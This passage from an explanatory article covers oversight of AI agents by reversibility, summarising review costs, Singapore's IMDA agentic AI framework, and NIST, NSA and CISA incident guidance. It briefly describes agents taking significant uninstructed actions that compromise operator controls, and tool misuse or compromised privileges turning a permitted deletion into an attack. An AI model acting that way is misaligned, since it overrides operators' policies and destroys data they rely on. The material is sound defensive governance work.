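Reviewing all 4,000 changes at one minute each would take about 67 hours a month, and the reviewers would be unlikely to keep catching 80%. Reviewing only the 200 hardest to undo would take just over three hours. Recovery doesn't help with disclosures, so approval and narrow permissions have to provide most of the protection.

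Some people will probably become careless once they know they can undo mistakes. In this example, though, raising the recovery rate from 90% to 99% cuts the expected loss to a tenth, so errors would have to become ten times as common to cancel the benefit. Repairs still take staff time, which a careless team would notice first. Counting every undo against the recovery allowance makes this work visible and eventually restricts the agent. Without that rule, carelessness would be a much more serious concern.

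### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's framework for agentic AI addresses reversibility directly. The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance, and Conventus Law, a legal publisher, groups it with the country's other non-binding instruments.

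IMDA's framework treats reversibility as one factor in how much harm an agent could do. It contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the organisation. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. For some payments, this is stricter than Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, under which a refundable payment could be R2. IMDA also advises giving each agent its own identity, with permissions that expire and never exceed those of the person who authorises it.

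IMDA refers readers to the non-profit Partnership on AI's September 2025 paper on detecting agent failures for more examples of when to involve people, and to OWASP, a software security organisation, for security threats. The threats IMDA lists include tool misuse and compromised agent privileges, either of which could turn a permitted deletion into an attack.

The document from NIST, NSA and CISA focuses more on preparing for incidents than on classifying individual actions. It recommends least privilege, practice drills and clean copies to recover from. It also recommends checking and strengthening the controls after an incident, before the agent resumes work. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, although the agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents.

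The agencies define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. If an attacker planted the instruction, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident. A company should log both kinds of incident, because the database needs the same repair either way. It should also log near-misses, which the document defines separately, such as a deletion that failed only because of a lock.

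More specific American guidance may follow. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that NIST planned security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies and researchers asked NIST to provide. Common requests, none of them binding on the companies, included narrowly scoped credentials, monitoring with rollback, and human oversight that increases with risk. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

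The order company can therefore reject most of this advice, but some of its obligations are mandatory. If it handles the personal data of people in the EU, the GDPR requires it to be able to restore that data promptly. Its contracts may add other duties. The law firm Pillsbury suggests that NIST's work on agent standards could eventually influence procurement requirements. If it does, a customer might demand evidence of a restore test before signing.
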